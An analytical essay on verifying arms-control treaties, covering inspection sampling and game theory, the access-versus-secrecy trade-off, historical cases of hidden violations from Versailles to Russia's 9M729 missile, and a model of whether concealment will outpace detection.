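The inspectors therefore have about a 68% chance of finding at least one breach, provided they recognise a breach when they see it. The chance would be 20% if only one site were in breach and about 90% if ten were, so random inspection is much better at catching widespread cheating than a single violation. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the five breaches, inspectors would have to visit 37 sites. Drawing a fresh sample of 20 each year would give them a 97% chance within three years, but by then the cheating might have achieved its purpose.

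If the state moves the five activities to an undeclared site, inspectors will not find them, even if they visit all 100 declared sites instead of 20.

Routine inspection of declared factories is still useful against a state that cheats in secret ones. Because it can't use its declared factories, the state has to build, supply and staff secret ones, which takes time and gives intelligence agencies more to notice. A single sighting of a secret factory would then prove a breach.

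### The inspection game

The sampling formula assumes a fixed number of breaches, but a state decides whether to cheat partly by guessing how often inspectors will come. Game theorists model this choice as the inspection game. If the inspectors never come, the state will cheat. If it always cheats, the inspectors will always come, and the state will no longer gain by cheating. But if the state never cheats, the inspectors will stop making expensive visits, and the state will be tempted again. No predictable plan is stable, so in equilibrium both sides randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

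For example, suppose a state gains 2 from an undetected breach and loses 8 if inspectors catch it. The state is indifferent between cheating and complying when inspectors come 20% of the time, because 0.8 × 2 equals 0.2 × 8. Suppose also that the inspectors lose 1 by inspecting, 20 by missing a breach, and nothing further by catching one. They are indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the state cheats 5% of the time, because 0.05 × 20 equals 1.

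Surprisingly, a heavier penalty reduces inspections but not cheating. Raising the penalty from 8 to 18 halves the inspection rate to 10%, but the state still cheats 5% of the time because that rate depends on the inspectors' costs. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the amount of cheating.

This result assumes that the inspectors can't commit in advance to how often they will inspect. If they could credibly promise to inspect slightly more than 20% of the time in the original example, the state would lose by cheating and stop. An inspection quota might provide that commitment, but treaties more often set a maximum. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and required neither to use them.

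### Exposing lawful preparations

European states made secrecy about military exercises a breach in itself, to make it harder to hide an attack behind a lawful exercise. A history of these measures by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes Russia, Ukraine and the United States, describes their aim as early warning and transparency, not limits on where states keep their forces. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 provided for early notification of exercises involving at least 25,000 people. In 1986 the states added annual exercise calendars, along with inspections to check them, and in 1990 they combined these rules in the Vienna Document.

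The thresholds are now lower. According to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012), states must give notice of any military activity involving at least 9,000 troops and allow observers at 13,000. Notice is normally due 42 days ahead, but a state that calls an exercise without warning its own troops may give notice when the exercise starts. A state can also stay below the threshold by presenting one large deployment as several small exercises. In 2012, the assembly's members were considering a resolution to lower the thresholds again.

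A state worried about a neighbour's unusual military activity can also demand an explanation, due within 48 hours. Ukraine did this on 11 February 2022, when well over 100,000 Russian troops were near its borders. Russia did not answer or attend the meeting that Ukraine then called, and it invaded on 24 February.

Under the procedure, Russia had to either explain the deployment or refuse in front of the other members, and it refused. But the refusal was weak evidence that an invasion was coming. Ukraine had made a similar request during the Russian build-up of April 2021, and Russia had stayed away from that meeting too, but did not invade that time. A state that wants to intimidate its neighbour has as much reason to keep silent as one that is about to attack.

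Satellite images and American intelligence had already revealed the build-up, so Ukraine learned little from the procedure. It might be more useful in a quieter crisis, where a state with nothing to hide would want to answer. But it depends on the suspected state caring how others interpret its silence, and a government that has already decided on war probably won't.

### A record with no known major failure

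Baker compares the strongest verification system of each of three kinds: IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol, US arms treaties with the Soviet Union or Russia that include on-site inspections, and the sensor network used to detect nuclear tests. He finds that none has had a known major failure. At most a few states are known to have attempted serious violations while these systems were in place, and Baker counts all the attempts as detected. Weaker systems did worse. The older IAEA inspections, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the states with those sites gave up or were caught before they had a bomb.

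This record includes only known attempts to cheat, which limits how much it can prove. It would look equally perfect whether three states had tried and all been caught, or ten had tried and seven had succeeded in secret. Even if there were no hidden cases, three is a small sample. A system that caught only 37% of attempts would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty.

The record becomes more convincing with time, because a state that completes a secret weapon may eventually test it, use it or lose an official who knows about it. A large violation from the 1990s would probably have come to light by now, though a small or recent one might not have.

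The states under the strongest systems are also self-selected. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and a government with something to hide has an obvious reason not to sign it, so the protocol's good record may partly reflect who joined. But strong inspections may also have persuaded some states not to cheat, and the record would not show those successes. The IAEA glossary reasonably calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

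Some violations have been detected without inspectors. American intelligence discovered that Russia had developed a missile banned by the INF Treaty after inspections under that treaty had ended in 2001. The record supports Baker's comparison between stronger and weaker systems better than it supports any estimate of how often the stronger ones work.

### Why access that would reassure one side can endanger the other

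If strong verification works this well, one might expect states to agree to it more often. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they don't. Their argument has six steps:

1. Arming is expensive. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and two rivals could both gain by settling on the same political terms without building the weapons.
2. A rival will keep such a deal only if the other side is likely enough to notice cheating.
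3. Any state can make its compliance visible by opening its territory to inspectors. Fear of secret cheating therefore can't be the whole explanation.
4. Access reveals other things too. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.
5. The inspecting state can't bind itself not to use what it learns. If access gives it a big enough advantage, it will prefer attacking or building up its own forces to keeping the deal.
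6. A deal therefore needs enough access to reassure one side but not so much that it endangers the other. Sometimes no level of access does both, and the two states fail to make a deal that would have benefited them.

They set out the second step in a mathematical model. Leaving aside the discount for delay, a state will keep the deal if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by having a deal, which is the most the other side could offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is the cheat's gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, either because the other side notices or because the cheat succeeds and reveals the weapon.

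In an invented example, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, a deal requires the other side to have at least a 44% chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 15%, the required chance of noticing rises to 76%. If the most access the state can safely allow gives the other side a 60% chance of noticing, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second, although both sides want a deal in both cases.

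Coe and Vaynman find that without the fourth step, a deal would always be possible, even if one side could break out quickly and decisively. With perfect monitoring, the other side would know about the breakout at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This conclusion is too optimistic for surprise moves. They assume that a newly armed state reveals its weapon immediately to gain bargaining power, but a state planning a surprise attack would hide it. They also assume that the other side reacts when it detects cheating, but in 1970 Washington had evidence against Egypt for weeks before it settled on a response.

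### Three cases of the trade-off

Iraq is their most striking example. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had to establish that Saddam Hussein had given up his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security organisation that had concealed the weapons also guarded him. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters.

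In recordings of their meetings, Saddam and his officials worried that inspections would threaten the regime's internal security. They obstructed visits mainly at the palaces and the security organisation's sites. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996.

This evidence explains the obstruction well. It is much harder to establish the further claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and Washington had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

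Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections for a different reason. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how low the country's stocks of war material had fallen, and that France, a friendly state, would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could easily count in the shipyards. They made no such deal on armies or air forces, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft and only inspectors could have checked.

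The INF Treaty shows how two sides can reduce the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. Its later proposal covered only one production plant on each side. American engineers designed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals' secrecy hid incompetence more than military strength. Moscow could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought the result good enough.

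Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't tell us how much of the spending an agreement would have prevented if inspections had been safer. Other disagreements often mattered too. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that the two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty both countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspectors.

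### Which weapons are easiest to verify

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on two features of the technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell the weapon from its civilian counterpart, which determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. The second is how widely armies and businesses use the technology, because inspectors looking at a common technology will see more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

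| | Easy to tell from civilian technology | Hard to tell from civilian technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Few other uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various kinds of verification | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections |
| **Many other uses** | Warships, aircraft: treaties that rely on states' own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970: no agreed limits |

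It is hard to tell what a nuclear plant is for, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear plants tend to be separate from the rest of a country's military, so an inspector learns little there about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no broader military concerns. They also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

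Anti-satellite weapons are the hardest case for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle banned as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites.

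The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both missiles and spaceflight. By 1971 its missiles were in hardened silos, while its space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch pads. The two explanations complement each other, since analysts needed satellites to see the silos.

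Vaynman and Volpe examine 29 episodes involving 24 technologies and judge that 23 strongly support their theory. They classified both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, which weakens this evidence. They also count the absence of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, although few governments would have wanted to limit motor vehicles. The theory is more useful for working out what kind of inspection a treaty would need than for predicting whether states will sign it.

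### Other explanations, and ways round the problem

Some writers think the trade-off is irrelevant because rivals don't want limits. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will give up capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington is reluctant to act on violations for fear of damaging the agreement. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), writes that states negotiate to gain advantage over a rival, as well as for disarmament and stability.

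Coe and Vaynman reply that hostile aims don't matter if monitoring is good enough, because the other side will notice and respond. They add that even a state seeking superiority should want to get it cheaply. The second point is sound, but the first depends on the other side actually responding. The institute's complaint about Washington therefore weakens their argument more than its complaint about hostile states does.

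In a later book of her own, Vaynman adds a political explanation. When a change of leader or unrest makes a rival less predictable, states that expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. This helps explain why the same two countries accept inspectors at one time and refuse them at another, which technology alone can't account for.

The most practical objection is that negotiators can design inspections to reveal less. Under managed access, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer their question another way. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this, partly because chemical companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. Other agreements restrict where inspectors can work. After the Korean War, for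 example, inspectors could count incoming weapons only at designated ports.

A cheating state can also exploit any restriction on inspectors. Under the convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. That is enough time to remove documents and some equipment, but not a large building. Managed access is therefore better suited to detecting violations that leave traces or involve things that are hard to move.

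An independent inspectorate could withhold its findings from the rival's army, but only if both sides trust it, and American use of the UN teams in Iraq has made that trust harder to establish. Sensors that report only "banned" or "not banned" require less trust. Daley, writing about limits on AI, warns that even harmless-looking reports can reveal a good deal when a rival combines them with satellite images and other data. A state also has to consider what its rival might infer from the stored records years later. The INF sensor avoided most of this danger because it checked a single object at one gate for only one thing.

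Any state can also withdraw the access it has given. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three other treaties that governments had already abandoned, including the INF Treaty. Shutting out inspectors is visible, unlike secret cheating, and should lead the other side to watch more closely with its own satellites. But Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, and its dispute with Washington over Ukraine gave it an obvious motive for the suspension, so the loss of information didn't show whether Russia had anything new to hide.

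## Secret programmes and movements under treaties: how they came to light

In five of the six cases below, another government or the press noticed something within about five years of the start of the violation, but establishing what it was often took much longer. Two periods are therefore worth measuring in each case. The discovery lag runs from the start of the violation to the first sign outsiders noticed, and the proof lag runs from that sign until little remained to dispute. Better satellites can shorten the discovery lag, but the proof lag depends more on the wording of the agreement and on how long the violator keeps denying the violation.

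### German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade tanks, submarines and military aircraft. From 1920 until January 1927, a commission of Allied officers visited barracks and factories in Germany, with more access than almost any later treaty has given. They found enough violations for the Allies to keep troops in Cologne past January 1925, when the troops had been due to leave.

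The German army moved some of its most sensitive work to places the commission could not visit. Under secret arrangements with the Soviet Union that began in the early 1920s, Junkers built aircraft near Moscow, and German pilots later trained at Lipetsk, south of the city. A German-funded office in the Netherlands designed submarines for foreign navies, which kept German engineers in practice.

Journalists and a politician exposed Germany's military collaboration with the Soviet Union. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the Junkers factory and on shipments of shells from the Soviet Union to Germany. About two weeks later Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described the collaboration in the German parliament, and the cabinet fell the next day. The Allies still withdrew their commission the following month, as they had just agreed to do, and the flying school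 stayed open until 1933. In March 1935 Germany itself announced that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription.

The Allied officers' main problem was where they could look. They could have doubled their visits to German factories without learning anything about Lipetsk.

### Egypt's missiles in the standstill zone

The Suez standstill of 1970 should have been much easier to check. The CIA review noted that the zone was small, mostly desert and seldom cloudy, and missile sites are visible from the air. But the United States could not confirm Israel's complaint of 8 August because its own baseline photographs came too late.

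The delay had ordinary causes. The State Department did not formally ask the CIA for help until 27 July, less than two weeks before the deadline. Senior intelligence officials met the next day, but they thought of monitoring mainly as a way to reassure Israel and did not discuss collecting a baseline. Only the U-2 reconnaissance aircraft could photograph the zone repeatedly at a reasonable cost, and it needed a foreign base. Time reported that British, Spanish and Turkish diplomats in Washington liked the idea, but officials in their capitals hesitated. Then Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, pressed for an earlier start to stop the missiles where they were, and the Americans moved the deadline forward at the last moment.

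The first U-2 flight produced almost no readable photographs because the camera was facing into the light. The Israelis knew the light was wrong for photographing the Egyptian side, so they assumed the Americans were photographing the Israeli side and complained. The Americans called off another flight during the argument that followed.

Once Washington had evidence, Egypt had an answer to each charge. American and Arab officials were using different maps, so Egyptian officials could visit the coordinates given in the first American protest and report that nothing was there. Egypt said that some of the sites were dummies. It also claimed that all the missiles had been hidden in the zone before the deadline. The Pentagon's intelligence agency thought this physically possible, since the zone covered 3,000 square miles and had plenty of warehouses and hangars. The CIA thought that the equivalent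 of 45 missile battalions would have been hard to hide without a trace. Both agencies considered the story unlikely because Egypt had had so little notice of the ceasefire.

By mid-October, the Americans had a set of cases that were hard to explain away. In each, a photograph taken during the ceasefire showed a missile site where an earlier photograph had shown empty ground.

The missing photographs may have mattered less than the quarrel over them suggests. Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, which summarised the build-up for President Nixon in October, put the number of sites that were probably operational at 15 to 25 just after the ceasefire and 17 to 23 on 3 September. It concluded that in the first two weeks the Egyptians seemed to have been doing roughly what they said, which was strengthening existing sites and perhaps moving some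 missiles around. The number of operational sites rose to about 60 by early October, after Washington's strong protest of 3 September and while American aircraft were photographing the zone regularly. A better baseline would have settled the argument about August, but it would not have prevented this later increase.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to do civilian pharmaceutical work. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much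 like one that grows them for weapons.

In April 1979 an accident at a military facility in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, released anthrax spores into the air and killed at least 66 people. Reports reached the Russian émigré press in the West later that year, and the US government raised the matter with Moscow in March 1980. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. This was plausible, since the region had a history of anthrax in livestock. Soviet doctors presented this explanation in the United States in 1988 and persuaded several American scientists.

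Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever it was sold or eaten, while an airborne release would have affected people downwind on a particular day. In 1994 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the Soviet account plausible, published its interviews with survivors and families. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility. Livestock had died further along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The evidence was very good, but the team could collect it only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

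The outbreak also revealed only part of the programme. The deaths showed that the facility had been handling a dangerous organism, but a laboratory that tests vaccines may also keep anthrax, so they did not prove that the country was preparing to use it as a weapon. People from inside the programme revealed the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described an effort far larger than Western governments had supposed. Britain and the United States privately confronted the Soviet leadership in 1990. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave further details. That same year, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged both the programme and the military origin of the outbreak.

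### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. A large radar can guide such defences, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a ten-storey radar in the Siberian interior near Krasnoyarsk. American analysts concluded that construction had been under way for several years and that planning had begun at least five years before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), a paper by an advocacy group that opposed further arms agreements, reported that the satellite was on a routine sweep, which would mean that nobody had told the analysts where to look.

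The photographs immediately showed where the radar was, but not what it was for. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty did not put the same limits on radars of that kind. The direction of its antenna suggested otherwise. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* argued that the antenna was ideally placed to close the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage and not very useful for tracking satellites. By April 1987 outsiders could judge for themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that *Jane's Defence Weekly* had published a photograph of the radar from a Swedish commercial satellite company.

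Soviet officials knew that the American charge was right. In a document dated 24 December 1986 and published by George Washington University, the Communist Party arms specialist Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced the interior of the country. He added that the Americans had heard numerous explanations about space and disputed them. Moscow kept to its explanation until October 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told parliament that a station the size of the Egyptian pyramids had been "an open violation" of the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

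The United States discovered the radar in 1983, long after construction had begun but still years before it would have worked. The radar never entered service. A state that builds something this large has to leave it exposed throughout construction.

### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to build nuclear weapons and to place its nuclear material under IAEA inspection. Inspectors checked the declared material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year and found it in order. They did not visit other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

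Iraq's secret nuclear programme had grown after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The United States had used it for the Hiroshima bomb and then given it up as inefficient, so analysts did not expect anyone to revive it. When the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list had two nuclear sites. According to the US Air Force's own survey of the war, inspectors later found more than twenty.

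After Iraq's defeat, the ceasefire terms of April 1991 required it to accept inspections at any site the UN or the IAEA named. An Iraqi engineer who had fled told the Americans about the magnets for enriching uranium. In late June, inspectors followed an intelligence tip to a base near Fallujah, where they photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme about a week later.

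Inspectors took four more years to learn that Iraq, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, had begun a crash effort to make a single bomb from the enriched uranium in its reactor fuel, which was under IAEA seal. This came out only in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents.

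### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It allowed missiles of the same range for ships and aircraft, and it allowed those to be tested from a fixed launcher on land. Daniel Coats, the head of American intelligence, said in a November 2018 press briefing, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, that Russia used this exception to disguise a forbidden missile. By his account, Russia first fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired it from a mobile launcher to a distance of less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked lawful to an observer who did not know that both used the same missile, which could fly a banned distance and also be launched from a truck.

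Development probably began by the mid-2000s. CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)*, an entry by a Washington research institute, dates the first flight tests to 2008, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* puts the first launch in 2007. American officials had noticed something by 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the dates of what followed:

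- Late 2011: the administration begins to tell members of Congress.
- 2013: American officials raise the matter with Russia.
- July 2014: the State Department accuses Russia in public but does not name the missile or give its evidence.
- December 2016: Russia apparently deploys the missile.
- Late 2017: Washington publishes the missile's Russian name.
- August 2019: the United States leaves the treaty.

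Part of the delay came from protecting sources. Coats said Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. Russia did not acknowledge the missile until Washington had published its name. It then said a maximum-range test in September 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military attachés the missile's container and said the extra length made room for a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away, since a container can't show how far a missile flies.

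Fragments from Ukraine are now the best public evidence. The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*, a Reuters report from 2026, describes photographs of debris marked 9M729. Ukrainian prosecutors say one such missile flew more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October 2025 before hitting a house near Lviv. Two outside groups of experts thought the debris was probably genuine, but Reuters could not confirm where or when the photographs were taken, and Ukraine is a party to the war. A flight in 2025 also doesn't prove what the missile could do in 2015, because Russia could have improved it after the treaty ended. Still, the flight makes the claimed 480-kilometre limit much harder to believe.

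### How long each case took

Several starting dates below are approximate. For Germany, the table covers only the secret work in the Soviet Union, and for Iraq, only electromagnetic separation.

| Case | Began | First noticed | Settled | Discovery lag | Proof lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | About 1922 | December 1926, by a newspaper | March 1935, by Germany's announcement | About 4 years | About 8 years |
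| **Egypt** | 7–8 August 1970 | 8 August, by Israel | Mid-October, by American photographs | Hours | About 10 weeks |
| **Soviet biological weapons** | 1975, when the ban took effect | Late 1979, after an accident | 1992, by admission after defections | 4 to 5 years | About 12 years |
| **Krasnoyarsk radar** | Several years before 1983 | July 1983, by satellite | October 1989, by admission | Several years | About 6 years |
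| **Iraq** | Early 1980s | 1991, through war and a defector | July 1991, by inspection and admission | About 9 years | Weeks |
| **9M729 missile** | Mid-2000s | 2008, by American intelligence | Russia still denies it | About 3 years | 6 years to a public accusation |

Whether satellites expose a secret site seems to depend less on its size than on whether it looks like only one thing and analysts already know what that thing looks like. Missile sites in a desert met both conditions. But a ten-storey radar went unnoticed for several years, and nobody recognised some of Iraq's enrichment plants, although they were big industrial buildings with heavy power supplies, standing in open country where satellites could photograph them. People who work on verification are therefore only partly right when they say, as they often do, that satellites find large fixed objects quickly. They also say that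 dual-use programmes, which could serve a civilian or permitted purpose, come to light through people.

Insiders or journalists did most to expose Germany's secret military work in Russia, the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iraq's crash effort to build a nuclear bomb. Russia's 9M729 missile appears to be an exception, since no defector has appeared in public. Its tests were disguised as permitted ones, but missile tests give off radio signals and follow flight paths that sensors can record, which biological research does not. The US government has never said how it connected the long-range tests from a fixed launcher with the shorter-range tests from a mobile one, so a human source may have helped.

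Better technology would have done little to shorten some of the longest delays in proving violations, because the proof came from the violators themselves. Germany announced its rearmament when it felt strong enough. The Soviet Union and Russia admitted violations under leaders who wanted better relations with the West, and Iraq did so after losing a war. A government that waits for a confession before treating a violation as proven may have to wait until the other side's politics change.

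### The cases that are missing

The table, like the inspection record that Baker compiled, leaves out violations that nobody found, so it makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose every secret programme has a 10% chance of discovery each year, so the average wait is ten years. A historian who looks back ten years after a group of programmes began will know of about 65% of them, and the average lag among those will be less than five years. The other 35%, which have the longest waits, will still be hidden.

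This bias is worst for recent programmes, because any that take a long time to discover haven't been discovered yet. The difference between three years for the 9M729 and nine for Iraq is therefore not good evidence that detection has improved.

The missing cases don't justify assuming that every suspect is guilty. After overlooking so much in Iraq before 1991, American analysts made the opposite error in 2002–03 and credited Iraq with weapons it no longer had.

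### What Iraq changed in nuclear inspection

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) trace the overhaul of nuclear inspection to Iraq and to North Korea's activities in the early 1990s. Before then, the IAEA could demand special inspections away from declared sites but hardly ever did. In 1993 it demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

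Under its existing powers, the IAEA began to swab surfaces at nuclear sites for dust, because a few particles of uranium can survive cleaning and show how highly enriched it is. It also became more willing to use satellite images and intelligence from member states. Other changes needed new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol of 1997 provided.

A state that accepts the protocol must also describe to the agency every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research even where no nuclear material is involved, and its factories for items such as centrifuge parts, and must report exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can normally visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the site. They can also ask to take samples at a place the state has not declared. If the state can't allow this,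 it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in some other way, for example at a neighbouring location.

These rules would have made Iraq's methods much riskier. At Tuwaitha, inspectors could have walked into the neighbouring buildings and swabbed them. The plants elsewhere would have been harder to find, because inspectors would still have needed a reason to name the right place. The protocol helps indirectly by letting the agency compare what a state reports about its research and factories with what other states report selling to it. If a factory makes centrifuge parts for no declared plant, the agency has reason to ask where the parts are going.

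The protocol is much less useful for detecting the last stage of building a bomb. Allison and Herzog point out that enriching uranium or extracting plutonium needs large plants or produces detectable emissions, whereas a small laboratory may be enough to assemble the weapon. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material. If a state acquires enough of it unnoticed, inspectors have probably missed their best chance to detect the programme.

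### Whether detection is getting easier

Observers have better tools than they did in 1983. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world daily, and some carry heat sensors that can detect a working reactor. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Intelligence agencies search shipping and financial records for suspicious purchases.

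States that want to hide a programme have better tools too. Allison and Herzog list 3D printing and computer-controlled machining, which could let a state make sensitive parts in a small workshop, and simulations that replace some visible tests. They are most concerned about AI systems that could supply expertise a state would otherwise need from experienced weapons scientists. Companies improve these tools for commercial reasons, whereas governments tend to improve detection in bursts after a crisis.

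They built a mathematical model of this race. It is a simulation with invented scales, and they say that it is not meant to predict the future. *P* is the ability to conceal a programme, and starts at 20. *D* is the ability to detect one, and starts at 50. The difference between them, *P* − *D*, therefore starts at −30, and a positive figure would favour the state that is hiding something. Concealment grows quickly at first and then levels off towards a ceiling of 120:

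*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

Here *t* is the time in years and *g* is the growth rate. The three versions use rates of 0.23, 0.33 and 1.19, for technologies that double every 36, 25 and 7 months at first. Detection rises in steps instead. With ordinary upgrades it gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. With a large investment, which they call a "moonshot", it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. The chance of detecting an attempt is:

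0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(*κ*(*P* − *D*)))

The constant *κ* controls how sharply the chance falls as concealment improves. It is 0.4 with ordinary upgrades and 0.6 with the large ones. Even the best-hidden programme has a 10% chance of discovery. (An earlier formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make better concealment easier to detect and is evidently a slip.)

In the basic version, there are 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, or one every twenty years. In a second version, states become bolder once concealment is far enough ahead of detection, and attempts can be up to four times as frequent. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

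| Concealment doubles every | Ordinary upgrades | Large upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, bolder states | Large upgrades, bolder states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **36 months** | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| **25 months** | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| **7 months** | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Large upgrades almost remove the risk when concealment improves slowly but do very little when it improves fastest, unless states also become bolder. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fastest case governments would do better to restrict the technologies or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

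If attempts occur at a steady rate, the results depend mostly on the year in which concealment overtakes detection. After that, nearly 90% of attempts escape detection, so the expected number of undetected attempts is about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, for each year that concealment is ahead. In the slowest version with ordinary upgrades, concealment is ahead for the last 3.7 years, which gives 0.17 undetected attempts and a 16% chance of at least one. In the fastest version, it is ahead for about nine years, which gives 0.40 undetected attempts and a 33% chance of at least one.

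That year depends on assumptions that nobody can check. Concealment can reach 120, but detection stops at 82 even after the large upgrades, so concealment will overtake detection if it grows fast enough. The calculation also has AI speed up only concealment. Allison and Herzog discuss how AI might help inspectors, but detection follows the same timetable whether concealment doubles in three years or in seven months. If an AI breakthrough improved the analysis of satellite images as quickly as it improved concealment, the bottom row of the table would look quite different.

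The historical cases raise two more doubts. At the starting gap of −30, the formula makes detection practically certain. That is higher than the 90% Allison and Herzog say they wanted to match, and hard to reconcile with a programme in Iraq that stayed hidden for nine years. The calculation also leaves out late discovery. Whether an attempt escapes detection depends only on the balance of technology at the time, but in reality observers may find a programme years later with better tools or through a defector. One of their checks on the figure of 0.05 attempts a year also has the selection problem, because it counts only programmes that somebody discovered.

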